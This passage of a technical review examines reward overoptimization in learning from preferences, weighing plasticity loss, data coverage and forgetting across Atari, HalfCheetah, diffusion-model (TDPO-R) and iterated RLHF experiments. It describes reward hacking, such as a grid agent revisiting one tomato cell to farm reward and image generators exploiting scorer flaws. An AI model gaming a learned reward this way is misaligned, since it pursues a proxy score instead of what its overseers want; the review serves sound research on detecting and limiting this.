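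The design of the experiment counts against a simple explanation based on plasticity. Extra updates to the reward model can't explain why larger budgets did more harm, because a larger budget increased the sampler's training but not the reward model's. The reward model always made five passes over its comparisons in each of 50 rounds. If the comparisons arrived evenly, it processed about 255,000 pairs, roughly 0.5% of the number in the Atari experiments.

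Loss of plasticity could still contribute if larger budgets made the data change more abruptly. A sampler that takes 160,000 steps between rounds may improve a lot before the next comparisons arrive, and Lyle and colleagues found that sudden changes in data damage networks more than gradual ones. But the old comparisons remained in the dataset, which would have made each change less abrupt.

In a simpler 10-by-10 grid, longer sampler training did not significantly harm relearners, although the learned reward moved further from the true one after 400,000 steps. This is only weak evidence against the coverage hypothesis, because the researchers calculated the relearner's policy in this task directly from the learned reward. The relearner therefore had no early stage when it performed poorly and needed guidance.

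### How to separate the explanations

Forgetting is a third possible cause. If a reward model stops training on old comparisons, it may forget what it learned about poor behaviour, and a new policy will begin by behaving poorly. In their Atari experiments, Christiano and colleagues trained the reward model on only the latest 3,000 labels, to give new ones enough weight. By the end of a run with 5,500 labels, the model would no longer be training on the first 2,500. McKinney and colleagues kept their comparisons, which makes forgetting less likely in HalfCheetah.

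The most useful test would be to train a fresh reward model on all the comparisons from a finished run, then freeze it and the original and train new policies against each. The resets in *The Primacy Bias in Deep Reinforcement Learning* similarly replace the weights and keep the data.

| Measurement | Lost plasticity | Poor coverage | Forgetting |
|---|---|---|---|
| New policies trained on the fresh network instead of the old one | They do better | They do equally badly | They do better if the fresh network also trains on the discarded comparisons |
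| Accuracy on early comparisons, using copies of the reward model saved in each round | It need not fall | It stays high | It starts high and then falls |
| New comparisons on the behaviour that the reward model misjudges | The old network needs more of them than the fresh one | Both networks learn quickly | The old network learns at least as quickly as the fresh one |

More than one cause may contribute, so it helps to measure the size of each effect. Suppose a sampler earns a true return of 5,000, while relearners earn 2,000 with the old reward model, 2,300 with a fresh one trained on the same data, and 4,700 with a fresh one whose data also include comparisons covering poor and intermediate behaviour. The network's training history would then account for 300 points of the 3,000-point shortfall and missing data for 2,400, with 300 unexplained.

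The two networks should reach a similar training loss before they are compared. Otherwise, the fresh one may do better only because it trained for a different length of time. Each condition also needs several seeds because chance differences between reward models can be large, as the grid experiment shows. Counting dormant neurons would be useful too, but it can't replace the comparison, because dormant neurons may be only a symptom of plasticity loss.

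### Reward models restarted in every round

The method in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* already restarts the reward network in every round. It begins with a flawed reward that a person has written, $r_{\text{proxy}}$, and adds a learned correction $g$:

$$\hat r(s,a,s') = r_{\text{proxy}}(s,a,s') + g(s,a,s')$$

$s$ is the current state, $a$ the action and $s'$ the next state. In each round, simulated annotators compare the behaviour of the current policy and a fixed reference policy. The researchers then give the correction network new random weights and train it on all the comparisons so far. The training loss discourages changes where the original reward already ranks a pair correctly. Where the original reward ranks a pair wrongly, the loss favours lowering the worse behaviour's score over raising the better one's.

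The researchers trained new policies on repaired rewards in three tasks. Much longer training went wrong only in glucose monitoring, where the policy gives insulin to a simulated patient with diabetes. The longer training did no harm in traffic control and improved the policy for managing a pandemic.

The network restarts in each round, so plasticity loss can't build up across rounds and the glucose failure must have another cause. The longer training may have led the policy to behaviour that the comparisons didn't cover. The researchers recommend training any new policy for about as many steps as each policy trained during the repair.

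The same study also tested a method that learned the entire reward from comparisons, again restarting its networks in every round. Its policies repeatedly improved and then got worse as comparisons accumulated. In one task, an agent on a small grid has to water every tomato plant. After 1,800 comparisons, the learned reward function rewarded the agent every time it entered a cell with a tomato plant, although the true one rewards only the first visit, so the policy stayed in one such cell and kept collecting the reward. Behaviour that visited more tomato cells had always won the comparisons, which fits both the true and the learned reward, so a fresh network can make this mistake as easily as an old one.

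Replacing the reference policy with a randomly initialized one barely changed the results of the repair method. The researchers conclude that the reference policy doesn't need to perform well, as long as it covers behaviour that the current policy doesn't. This supports the view that coverage is important to how well a learned reward works. The experiment doesn't show whether restarting the network helped, because no version of the method kept the old weights.

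### A reward model that stopped learning

The closest we have to a direct observation of a reward model losing its ability to learn comes from robot control. In *Residual Reward Models*, Cao, Rogel-García and colleagues (2025) first trained a reward model to imitate demonstrations, then switched it to learning from preferences. At the switch, its gradient fell almost to zero and the model stopped changing. In a task where a robot arm has to press a button, the resulting policy levelled off at a 20% success rate.

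Cao and colleagues' own method reached 100% with the same imitation reward. It freezes the old reward and trains a new network to add a correction, much as plasticity injection does for critics. The new network also takes the old reward's value as an input, so it can correct even a thoroughly wrong reward. When the researchers reversed the sign of a hand-written reward, the combined model still reached 100%.

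A small gradient alone doesn't prove that a network has lost plasticity, so the network should be compared with a fresh one. PEBBLE, a standard method that learns its reward model from preferences without such a starting reward, succeeded about 72% of the time on the same task, even with noisy labels. Imitation training therefore seems to have left the reward model worse at learning from preferences than a fresh network, which would count as a loss of plasticity, though the two figures come from different experiments. Cao and colleagues blame the sudden change of loss function, which wouldn't occur in a reward model that learns from preferences throughout. The low success rate shows only that the policy usually failed to press the button, not that it exploited the reward model.

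Changing the loss function doesn't always cause this problem. The method in *RIME* (2024) first trains the reward model to predict the bonuses an agent gets for exploring, then trains it on preferences. Performance dropped less at the switch and recovered faster than without this preparation. Earlier training can therefore help or hinder a reward model, depending on what the model learned and how well that suits the next stage.

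No published study appears to have compared resetting a preference-trained neural reward model with continuing to train it in a game or control task. The nearest comparison used decision trees, which score behaviour with a hierarchy of simple rules. In *Reward Learning with Trees*, Bewley, Lawry and colleagues (2022) taught agents to handle simulated aircraft and updated the tree as preferences arrived. When they extended the existing tree at each update, it got stuck in poor early solutions, so they regrew it from scratch on all the preferences instead. Trees have no neurons that can go dormant, so a reward model can get stuck on its early data for reasons that can't be detected by counting dormant neurons.

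## The image-generation experiment that found dormant neurons protective

*Confronting Reward Overoptimization for Diffusion Models* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) reports the best-known experiment on dormant neurons and reward overoptimization. The researchers trained an image generator to raise a reward model's score while resetting different groups of neurons. Resetting dormant neurons made overoptimization worse, and resetting active ones reduced it. They concluded that dormant neurons protect against overoptimization, although Sokar and colleagues had found with ReDo that recycling such neurons helps. The neurons belonged to a critic and the reward model stayed frozen, so the experiment is only indirect evidence about reward models that lose plasticity.

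### Image generation as a series of decisions

A diffusion model makes an image by starting from random noise and removing a little of it at a time. The generator in these experiments, Stable Diffusion v1.4, took 50 steps. At each step it takes the current noisy image $x_t$ and the text prompt $c$, predicts a slightly cleaner image, and adds a small amount of fresh noise:

$$p_\theta(x_{t-1} \mid x_t, c) = \mathcal{N}\big(\mu_\theta(x_t,t,c),\ \sigma_t^2 I\big)$$

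Here $\mu_\theta$ is the network's prediction and $\sigma_t$ sets the amount of new noise. Sampling goes from $x_{50}$, which is pure noise, to $x_0$, the finished image.

Each step is partly random, so reinforcement learning can raise or lower the probability of a given result. The state is the noisy image, its step number and the prompt, the action is the next image, and the policy is the diffusion model. A reward model scores only the finished image, and an earlier method, DDPO, uses that score for all 50 steps. Zhang and colleagues argued that ignoring the intermediate images encourages overfitting to the final score, so they designed temporal diffusion policy optimization (TDPO) to give each step its own reward. TDPO-R adds regular resets of the critic's active neurons.

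The experiment used four existing scorers. PickScore and HPSv2 each served both as a reward model and as a judge of generators trained on other rewards. The other two scorers each had only one of these roles.

| Scorer | What it is | Use in the experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Aesthetic Score | A small network that rates images from the features of CLIP, a model trained to match images with text | Reward, with 45 animal names as prompts |
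| PickScore | A CLIP-type model fine-tuned on human preferences | Reward, with the same 45 prompts, and judge |
| HPSv2 | Another CLIP-type model fine-tuned on human preferences | Reward, with 802 prompts, and judge |
| ImageReward | A preference model built on BLIP, a different image-and-text model | Judge only |

### The critic and the reset rule

These scorers learned from finished images, so their scores for noisy ones mean little. Zhang and colleagues therefore trained a critic to make a prediction at every step. It decodes the noisy image, passes it through the reward model's own encoder (the part that turns an image into a list of features), and feeds the features to a small network with five layers of 1,024, 128, 64, 16 and 1 units. Only these five layers learn. If $V_\phi(x_t,c)$ is the critic's output and $R(x_0,c)$ the frozen reward model's score for the finished image, the reward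 for the step is

$$\mathcal{T}_\phi(x_t,c) = R(x_0,c) - V_\phi(x_t,c)$$

Each round of training, or epoch, goes as follows:

1. The generator makes 256 images and saves all the intermediate versions.
2. The reward model scores the finished images, and the critic's predictions turn those scores into a reward for every step.
3. The algorithm works through the 50 steps from the noisiest to the cleanest, updating the generator and the critic at each. Every update averages over 128 images, which makes two updates per step and 100 per epoch.
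4. At the end of every tenth epoch, TDPO-R resets the critic's active neurons.

The critic therefore gets 1,000 updates between resets. To find the active neurons, Zhang and colleagues used the dormancy score with a threshold of 0, so a neuron counts as active if it responds to any input in the sample. The reset randomizes the weights into and out of each active neuron. A weight between two hidden neurons keeps its value only if both are dormant. If a fifth of the neurons in each of two neighbouring layers are dormant, 4% of the weights between those layers survive, so resetting the active neurons comes close to resetting the whole critic.

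### What each reset did

Zhang and colleagues measured overoptimization by training the generator on one scorer and scoring its images with another, which they call cross-reward generalization. They plotted the second score against the training reward to compare methods at the same training reward, even if one had learned faster. If the second score falls or barely rises while the training reward climbs, the generator is overoptimizing.

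They judged generators trained on Aesthetic Score with ImageReward, those trained on HPSv2 with PickScore, and those trained on PickScore with HPSv2. In all three cases, TDPO and TDPO-R did better than DDPO and AlignProp, a method that passes the reward model's gradient straight back to the generator. Both methods also did better on eight animals absent from the training prompts. Making DDPO update as often as TDPO sped up its learning but worsened its overoptimization.

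The generated images are consistent with these results. At an aesthetic score of about 7, AlignProp's images all had the same painting style. DDPO's were photographic, with similar sunlight and grassy backgrounds even when the prompt was "shark" or "fish". TDPO and TDPO-R produced both paintings and photographs, with more varied backgrounds.

The comparison of resets used generators trained on Aesthetic Score.

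| Neurons reset | Result compared with TDPO without resets |
|---|---|
| Critic, dormant only | More overoptimization |
| Critic, all | More overoptimization, but less than with dormant-only resets |
| Critic, active only (TDPO-R) | Less overoptimization |
| Generator, dormant only | No clear difference |
| Generator, active only | The generator struggled to raise its reward at all |

TDPO-R also did better than TDPO with a KL penalty. The generator's results mean less than the critic's because the researchers trained only small sets of weights added to its layers, and almost none of the neurons there were dormant. They had to raise the threshold to 0.1 to find enough dormant neurons to reset. Resetting the active neurons erased most of what the added weights had learned.

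Without resets, the share of dormant neurons in the critic rose slowly during training. Resetting dormant neurons lowered it, and resetting active ones raised it considerably. Dormant neurons stayed dormant, with 100% overlap between earlier and later measurements. Zhang and colleagues take this to mean that dormant neurons are a form of regularization that adapts to the reward model's flaws, while active neurons carry the primacy bias. On this view, TDPO-R works because it removes the bias and keeps the regularization.

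### How the critic affects the generator

The equations suggest a more limited role for the critic than this interpretation needs. It learns by minimizing the squared difference between its prediction and the final score:

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\big(V_\phi(x_t,c) - R(x_0,c)\big)^2\Big]$$

The critic's best possible prediction is the average score of the finished images that can follow from $x_t$. The reward for a step, $R - V_\phi$, is the amount by which the finished image's score exceeds the critic's prediction, so the critic is a baseline, as it is in PPO. Once the critic is accurate, the average step reward is zero for any generator, so training can't be maximizing the step rewards, although the paper gives that as its objective.

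To update the generator, TDPO multiplies each step's reward by the gradient of a probability ratio, $p_\theta / p_{\text{old}}$, where $p_{\text{old}}$ is the generator that produced the images. The critic's contribution to the average update is

$$\mathbb{E}_{x_{t-1}\sim p_{\text{old}}}\!\left[V_\phi(x_t,c)\,\nabla_\theta \frac{p_\theta(x_{t-1}\mid x_t,c)}{p_{\text{old}}(x_{t-1}\mid x_t,c)}\right] = V_\phi(x_t,c)\,\nabla_\theta \!\int\! p_\theta(x_{t-1}\mid x_t,c)\,dx_{t-1} = 0$$

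because probabilities always add up to 1. This holds whether the critic's prediction is accurate, badly wrong or random. If the frozen reward model overrates grassy backgrounds, the average update favours them just as strongly after a reset as before it.

An invented example shows what does change. The generator is equally likely to move from some noisy image to A, which leads to a final score of 7, or to B, which leads to 5. The table shows how much a single sampled image pushes the generator towards A.

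| Critic's prediction | Push if A is sampled | Push if B is sampled | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 (accurate) | +0.5 | +0.5 | +0.5 |
| 0 (just reset) | +3.5 | −2.5 | +0.5 |
| 7 for A, 5 for B | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With an accurate critic, either sample pushes the generator towards A by the right amount. After a reset, the average push is the same, but single samples vary around it with a standard deviation of 3. Averaging over 128 images reduces the standard deviation to 0.27, which is still about half the size of the average push, so the generator's updates are noisier until the critic relearns.

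The last row covers an inconsistency in the paper. Its formal definition ties the reward to the image a step produces, but its update rule uses the image the step started from. Under the formal definition, an accurate critic would cancel the entire update, so the generator would learn nothing. TDPO raised its training rewards faster than DDPO, which is consistent with the update rule, where the critic acts as a baseline.

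Two details of the implementation complicate this. The first is clipping, which stops a sampled step from becoming more likely once its probability has risen by 0.01% within an epoch. If a freshly reset critic predicts about 0 and all the scores are positive, training raises the probability of every sampled step, and clipping can stop the increase at the same limit for good and bad images. The updates would then depend less on the reward for a while.

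The other is normalization. *Aligning Few-Step Diffusion Models with Dense Reward Difference Learning* (Zhang, Shen and colleagues, 2024) mentions that earlier methods such as DDPO rescale rewards separately for each prompt. TDPO builds on DDPO's code. If it keeps this step, the average reward is close to 0, so a reset critic that predicts 0 is not far off and a reset does much less damage.

Some evidence suggests that a poor critic slows learning. When Zhang and colleagues trained on HPSv2 but gave the critic the encoder from Aesthetic Score, the generator became clearly worse at raising its reward. Liang, Zhang and Yang (2026), in *Explicit Critic Guidance for Aligning Diffusion Models*, trained a critic with the same loss and also used the final score minus the critic's prediction, which they call an advantage and not a reward. When their generator started learning before the critic had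 any training, it scored 0.54 on GenEval, which checks whether an image contains what the prompt asked for. It scored 0.64 when the critic first trained alone for 15 iterations. Longer warm-ups helped less, with scores of 0.61 after 50 iterations and 0.59 after 100. Every reset in TDPO-R partly recreates this problem, and the method has no warm-up.

Slower learning alone can't explain TDPO-R's advantage, because the comparison is at equal training reward. The resets must have changed which high-scoring images the generator learned to produce. Noise and clipping could both do that, but there is no obvious reason why either would lead to images that other scorers rate higher.

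### Does dormancy act as regularization?

A neuron with a dormancy score of exactly 0 outputs nothing for any input in the sample, so it doesn't affect the critic's predictions on those inputs and can't store a learned defence against the reward model's flaws. It's also unsurprising that such neurons stay dormant, because dead ReLU neurons tend to stay dead whether or not that is useful. The regularization account can still claim that a critic with fewer working neurons fits less closely. But this critic is a baseline, so a looser fit makes the updates noisier and doesn't change the reward.

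The resets provide the best evidence for the account. Resetting all neurons and resetting only the active ones both replace most of the critic's weights, yet they had opposite effects. The main difference is that a full reset revives the dormant neurons. Resetting only the dormant neurons did the most harm, although it should usually disturb the critic's predictions least, so that disturbance doesn't explain the results well. It may still do some harm, though. Zhang and colleagues describe reinitializing a neuron's parameters to their original distributions, which would make the critic's predictions jump, whereas ReDo's resets leave the output unchanged.

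A result in the paper's appendix is evidence against this explanation. The researchers also ran TDPO-R with leaky ReLU, which lets through a small fraction of a negative sum. A leaky ReLU neuron's average activation is almost never exactly 0, so at a threshold of 0 practically every neuron counts as active, and TDPO-R resets practically the whole critic. If reviving or replacing dormant neurons were harmful, this version should have done about as badly as the full reset, but with PickScore as the judge it did better than standard TDPO-R. Leaky ReLU also changes how the critic learns, so this isn't a clean test, but the result is hard to explain if the benefit depends on preserving dormant neurons.

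Chance could also explain why two nearly identical interventions had opposite effects in single runs. The paper's table of settings lists one random seed, 42, for every method, and the comparison of resets covers only one training reward. Coste and colleagues found that reward models trained on identical data with different seeds make different errors. Reinforcement learning adds more variation, so the first step is to repeat the runs.

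Repeating the experiment could also separate the explanations with little extra work. One version could use a critic that starts with fewer neurons. If it protected as well as a critic with many dormant neurons, the critic's size would explain the protection. A second version could pause the generator after each reset until the critic has relearned, which would remove most of the extra noise. If TDPO-R then lost its advantage, the noise was responsible. A third could replace the critic with the average score for each prompt, which has no neurons to go dormant. If this version overoptimized no more than TDPO-R, the protection would not require dormancy.

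### Other reward models as judges

The comparison of resets used no human ratings. It relies on ImageReward, HPSv2 and PickScore to detect when images get worse, but later work shows that such scorers miss a common kind of damage.

In *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026) collected 202 pairs of images with human labels. Both images in a pair came from the same prompt, but only one had artifacts such as duplicated limbs or a bent tennis racket. They measured how often each scorer rated the clean image higher, counting ties as half. The rate was 68% for ImageReward, 53% for HPS and 42% for Aesthetic Score, compared with 50% for guessing. A generator could therefore learn to produce more artifacts without lowering its HPS score. ImageReward, the main judge in the comparison of resets, was the best of the three but still rated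 the flawed image higher in 62 pairs.

Judges can also share a bias with the reward. When Hong and colleagues trained a generator on HPS, its Aesthetic Score rose too, even though its images became oversaturated and matched their prompts less well. Anyone judging by Aesthetic Score would have seen an improvement. Two of the three main pairings in the TDPO experiments pair PickScore with HPSv2, and both are CLIP-type models fine-tuned on human preferences. The pairing of Aesthetic Score with ImageReward is more independent because ImageReward builds on a different model.

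Cross-reward evaluation does detect some reward hacking. In *Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment*, Ba, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained an image generator on CLIP's score alone. After 400 steps, that score had risen by 7.3%, while the score from HPS, a preference model, had fallen by 2.8% and the score from HP, a stronger one, by 4.4%. The three models also differ in accuracy. On two sets of human comparisons, CLIP predicted people's choices 60% of the time, HPS 73%, and HP 88%.

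Ba and colleagues also warn that an average score can rise while some images get much worse. If nine images in ten gain 0.1 on a judge's scale and the tenth loses 0.5, the average rises by 0.04. They propose measuring the share of images that improve on every scorer and the share that get worse on every scorer. The evaluations of TDPO-R used average scores, so they can't show whether its advantage came from many slightly better images or from fewer very bad ones.

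Together, the judges' scores and the published images are reasonable evidence that TDPO and TDPO-R keep more variety in style than DDPO does. They are much weaker evidence about artifacts, and the ranking of the resets depends mainly on the judges' scores.

### Reward hacking in image generation since 2024

No published study appears to have repeated the neuron resets in image generation. The closest later work is Liu and colleagues' ReGraMa, which resets neurons with small gradients. Their tests included diffusion models, but as policies for control tasks, where the reward doesn't come from a learned model. ReGraMa improved performance by resetting inactive neurons, whereas TDPO-R resets active ones.

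One reason for the lack of repeats may be that many newer methods have no critic. GRPO, for example, uses a group's average score in place of a critic's prediction. *TMPO* (2026) compares its method with four that normalize scores in this way, but not with TDPO-R. The follow-up by Zhang and colleagues, which has the same first author as the TDPO paper, also drops the critic. It has the reward model score a few of the intermediate images and estimates the remaining scores from how similar the images are.

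The other half of the TDPO argument is that using one final reward for every step causes overoptimization. *Explore or Converge?* (2026) also traces reward hacking in diffusion models mainly to this practice, because different stages of denoising do different things. But if TDPO's critic is a baseline, TDPO also uses the same final score for every step and only subtracts a prediction from it. TDPO's results would then not be good evidence that separate rewards for each step prevent overoptimization.

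Liang and colleagues still saw reward hacking with a critic of the same form. Generators trained on GenEval alone drew the right objects but left out the backgrounds. A KL penalty slowed this, but runs with and without the penalty looked much the same at similar rewards. Adding HPS as another reward delayed the problem and made it less severe, but the shortcuts could still dominate after long enough training.

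*Reward Sharpness-Aware Fine-Tuning for Diffusion Models* (2026) looks for the cause in the reward model itself. A reward model is sharp where a tiny change to an image changes its score a lot, so the generator can easily gain points there. Greater sharpness correlated with lower human preference (−0.80 for PickScore and −0.67 for ImageReward). The proposed remedy gives each image the lowest score among its close neighbours. An image that scores 8 gets a 5 if slight changes lower its score to 5, while an image that scores 7 gets a 6.8 if its lowest-scoring neighbour gets 6.8. It would be worth measuring a reward model's sharpness before and after it loses plasticity, because sharpness concerns the reward model's own errors, which dormant neurons in a critic can't change.

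Hong and colleagues found artifacts under every reward they tried, including combinations. To reduce them, they added a reward from a model that can read images and text. They gave this model about 200 labelled examples and had software rewrite its instructions until it could tell clean images from flawed ones. It preferred the clean image in 80% of their test pairs. Adding this reward to HPS raised a 1-billion-parameter generator's realism score on a benchmark from 0.45 to 0.58, but lowered its aesthetic score from 0.61 to 0.55.

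All these reward models stayed frozen while the generator learned. Mao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *The Image as Its Own Reward*, retrained theirs, so their work is closer to the question of plasticity. They started with PickScore and a set of high-quality reference images made by a stronger generator. Whenever images from the generator being trained outscored the reference images on average, they took this as a sign of reward hacking and trained PickScore to tell the two groups apart, using the reference images as the good examples. They updated only the last two layers of the part that processes images, over 1,000 iterations.

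The retrained reward model led to better images at almost the same score. The generator reached a PickScore of 22.78, compared with 22.82 for Flow-GRPO, which used a frozen PickScore, and 21.70 before training. Twelve human evaluators compared the images, and the version with the retrained reward model won 70% of the comparisons on image quality. But some of PickScore's bias remained. Against the original generator, the new one won 72.6% of comparisons on aesthetics but tended to lose on image quality.

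This agrees with the results from maths problems and Atari games, where correcting a reward model during training also limited exploitation. It doesn't show whether the reward model became harder to correct, because Mao and colleagues didn't measure dormant neurons or compare the retrained PickScore with a fresh copy. They report that the generator's images outscored the reference images throughout training. If those scores came from the retrained model, retraining never corrected it enough to score the reference images higher. Lost plasticity could cause that, but so could the generator's learning rate, which was 60 times the reward model's.

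They also tried a reward model made of DINO, a general-purpose image model that they kept frozen, and a small trainable part that judges whether DINO's features come from a reference image. Human evaluators preferred the resulting images to the original generator's on aesthetics, image quality and match with the prompt. In 93.5% of comparisons, they also rated the image quality above that of Flow-GRPO trained on PickScore. Continued training can't damage frozen features, so only the small trainable part could lose plasticity, and a developer could easily replace it. But the reward model can never learn to detect a flaw that DINO's features don't capture.

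## Language reward models retrained over several rounds

A developer with new comparisons can retrain the reward model from its original pretrained weights or continue training from its current ones. Plasticity loss can build up from round to round only if the developer continues from the current weights. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) restarted its reward models in every round, so its results show how well retraining works without accumulated plasticity loss. Several newer systems keep updating a single reward model, but their developers haven't measured whether it gets worse at learning from new comparisons.

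### Four rounds with a fresh reward model in each

Wolf and colleagues used AlpacaFarm, a collection of 52,000 instructions for simulated experiments on human feedback. As in Gao and colleagues' experiments, a larger gold reward model replaced the annotators. It had 7 billion parameters, compared with 410 million for the policy and 70 or 160 million for the reward models under test. Each of the four rounds had three steps:

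1. The latest policy wrote two responses to each of 1,000 instructions, and the gold model marked the better one.
2. A new reward model trained for five passes over the comparisons.
3. PPO trained the policy against that reward model for 6,000 steps.

The KL penalty had a coefficient of 0.0001, so a policy 200 nats from its starting point lost just 0.02 points of reward. The researchers measured gold scores on 2,000 other instructions and ran nearly every configuration with eight random seeds.

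In the first round, the gold score turned negative once the KL divergence passed about 200 nats. By the fourth round, it stayed positive even at high KL divergences if the policy was also restarted each round. Most methods gained little after the third round, and a small amount of overoptimization remained after the fourth.

Pooling the comparisons from all rounds worked best, especially between 50 and 200 nats. Training on only the latest 1,000 comparisons, or on 1,000 drawn equally from all rounds, worked less well but still prevented the collapse. The pool held 4,000 comparisons by round four, so part of its advantage came from having more data. But a reward model trained on only the latest 1,000 had no more data than the one in round one. It was probably harder to exploit because its comparisons came from a policy that had already been optimized.

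Every reward model in the study started from the same base weights, with a new random output layer, so plasticity loss could not build up across rounds. The overoptimization that remained after round four must have another cause, such as too few comparisons or reward models too small to imitate the gold model.

Continuing to train one reward model might not have changed much at this scale. With pooled data, it would have processed about 50,000 pairs over the four rounds, a thousandth of the number in Ibarz and colleagues' Atari experiments. Repeating this study to look for plasticity loss would probably require many more rounds.

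Average scores can also hide errors among the highest-scoring responses, which influence the policy most. Wolf and colleagues therefore rescaled the proxy and gold scores to the same mean and spread and compared their whole distributions. The two distributions diverged again in every round once the policy had drifted far enough, most quickly in round one, so even a fresh reward model scores reliably only within a limited range.

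The researchers also tried reusing old reward models. With 70 million parameters, averaging the scores or the weights of the reward models from all rounds did about as well as using the latest one. With 160 million parameters, using the average or the lowest of their scores did nearly as well by round four as pooling the data. A developer who restarts in every round can therefore still benefit from the earlier reward models, but combining their scores requires running several models at once.

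Even a reward model that learns perfectly from each round might never stabilize. Wolf and colleagues connect their set-up to a theory of models whose predictions change the data they later train on. In this theory, a reward model is stable if optimizing a policy against it and then retraining returns the same reward model. Repeated retraining will reach a stable reward model if the loss is well behaved and small changes to the reward model cause only small changes in the data. RLHF generally breaks the second condition, because a slightly different reward model can lead PPO to a very different policy. Exploitation that persists over many rounds is therefore not, on its own, a sign of lost plasticity.

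### Policies that did not recover

The policies that failed to recover in these experiments were ones that carried weights over from earlier rounds. Wolf and colleagues compared three starting points for the policy in each round: the original fine-tuned model, the final policy from the previous round, and a blend

$$\theta_k^{\text{init}} = (1-\eta)\,\theta_{k-1}^{\text{init}} + \eta\,\theta_{k-1}$$

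where $\theta_{k-1}^{\text{init}}$ and $\theta_{k-1}$ are the policy's weights at the start and end of the previous round, and $\eta$ sets how much of the previous round's training to keep.

Restarting from the original model was the most reliable choice. Policies carried over from the previous round overoptimized again in the second round and never recovered, and their average gold score did not rise above zero in rounds three and four. With reward model data sampled in the same way, restarted policies improved in every round. Blended policies improved steadily on average, especially with the larger reward model, but the seeds with the worst overoptimization did not recover.

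Wolf and colleagues attribute the failure to falling entropy, meaning that the policy's responses became less varied. A policy that writes nearly the same response every time gives PPO little variation to learn from. It also produces pairs of similar responses, which provide little information for training the next reward model. The policies may have lost plasticity too, but the researchers didn't test for this.

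These runs used a new reward model in every round but kept the old policy. True quality stayed low even as the developer kept collecting comparisons and retraining, so that pattern does not by itself show that a reward model has stopped learning.

### One reward model, updated thousands of times

In *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, Asghari, Chute and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) ran both kinds of retraining in the same set of experiments. They based their policies and reward models on Gemma, a language model with 9 billion parameters, and simulated the annotators with a reward model based on the much larger Gemini 1.5 Pro. Comparisons arrived in batches of 64, up to about 200,000 in total.

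- **Offline:** the starting policy writes all the responses, and the reward model and policy each train once.
- **Periodic:** after every 400 batches, the reward model and the policy return to their starting weights and train on all the comparisons so far.
- **Online:** one reward model and one policy continue throughout, with an update after every batch.

Over the full run, the periodic method restarted about eight times, while the online method updated the same reward model about 3,100 times. Both did much better than the offline method.

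Asghari and colleagues report that earlier online methods improve for a while and then collapse. Going back to a policy saved before the collapse, or lowering the learning rate, avoided the worst of it but gave up some performance. Their own remedy changes one term in the policy's update. For a response $y$ paired with an alternative, the update is

$$\Big(p - \tfrac{1}{2} + \epsilon\Big)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$$

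plus a penalty for moving away from a running average of the policy's own recent weights. Here $p$ is the reward model's probability that annotators would prefer $y$, and $\epsilon$ is a small positive number that the researchers call an affirmative nudge.

Suppose $p$ is 0.6 for one response and 0.4 for the other. Without the nudge, the update raises the probability of the first response with a weight of 0.1 and lowers that of the second with the same weight. With an invented value of $\epsilon = 0.02$, the weights become 0.12 and −0.08. Lowering the probability of a response moves probability to others that the policy hasn't written, some of which may be nonsense. The nudge may help by reducing this shift, although the paper offers no explanation.

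The remedy changed how the policy was updated but not how the reward model was updated. The simplest explanation is that the earlier methods' collapses began in the policy, as they seem to have done in Wolf and colleagues' experiments. If the reward model had instead lost its ability to learn, changing the policy's update would not be an obvious cure, though it could still help indirectly, because a policy that drifts less gives the reward model less to learn.

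Comparing periodic with online training can't show whether the continued reward model lost plasticity, because the two methods differ in how often they collect responses from a new policy, whether the policy restarts, and how many times they use each comparison. Asghari and colleagues didn't report dormant neurons or any other measure of plasticity, and they didn't compare the final online reward model with a fresh one trained on the same comparisons. The online reward model kept learning well enough to support a strong policy, so a severe loss of plasticity over 200,000 comparisons is unlikely.

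A milder loss of plasticity could be hard to detect because the paper's best method also selects informative comparisons. It adds 100 small networks to the reward model, all using the same features from the main network. For each prompt, the policy generates 16 responses, and the method requests a comparison of the pair on which the small networks disagree most. With fewer than 20,000 comparisons, this method matched the offline method with 200,000. If each comparison provides much more information, the reward model could become slower to learn without any visible drop in performance.

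Sharing features could also make the method miss comparisons that the reward model needs. If lost plasticity makes those features too coarse to separate a sound response from an exploit, all 100 small networks will score the two equally. The method will then rarely select that pair for comparison.

The researchers also project that a million comparisons chosen this way would be as useful as a billion offline ones. They fitted the curve $w(n) = 1 - 0.5\,(n/a)^{-b}$ to the win rates, where $n$ is the number of comparisons and $a$ and $b$ are constants, and extended it to five times the length of their runs. The projection assumes the networks will keep learning at the same pace, which a gradual loss of plasticity would prevent.

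Hong and colleagues also kept updating one reward model in their maths experiments with Cooper, and this avoided the collapse they saw at around step 120 with a frozen one. Each update paired an answer that the rule-based checker had accepted with a version that another language model had rewritten to be wrong. The reward model never trained on the policy's own exploits as bad examples, so it must have become harder to exploit through more general learning. This suggests it kept a useful amount of plasticity, although nobody compared it with a fresh copy.

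### Updating only a small part of the reward model

*Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (Huang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) proposes R2M, a method that needs less compute. It gives the reward model an additional input, the policy's hidden states, which are the lists of numbers the policy computes internally as it reads a prompt and response. A new attention module selects the useful parts of these states and combines them with the reward model's own features. R2M trains only this module and the final scoring layer. When the policy and reward model each have 8 billion parameters, the module has about 34 million, or 0.4% of the reward model's total.

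At the start of training, the blend contains only the reward model's original features. Their share then falls along a cosine curve to a minimum of 60% or 70%, depending on the policy, so most of the final score still comes from features that never change.

In the dialogue experiments, the policy wrote eight responses to each of 64 prompts in each of 100 rounds. The table shows how often a judge preferred the trained policy's responses over reference responses. Huang and colleagues evaluated dialogue with AlpacaEval 2, a standard chat benchmark, and used GPT-4 to judge summaries of forum posts.

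| Reward model | Dialogue, 8-billion-parameter policy | Summaries, 2.8-billion-parameter policy |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen | 30.2% | 75.3% |
| Further training before the policy's training began | 32.2% | 67.3% |
| Only the scoring layer updated | 31.8% | 66.9% |
| R2M with the new module untrained | 27.4% | 50.6% |
| R2M | 38.2% | 81.6% |

R2M produced the best policies, and its reward model also became more accurate. On 1,024 held-out comparisons, the reward model chose the preferred response 72.3% of the time before the module was added, 69.2% with the untrained module and 78.6% after training. Replacing the policy's hidden states with random noise lowered the dialogue win rate to 26.4%, so the information in those states affected the result.

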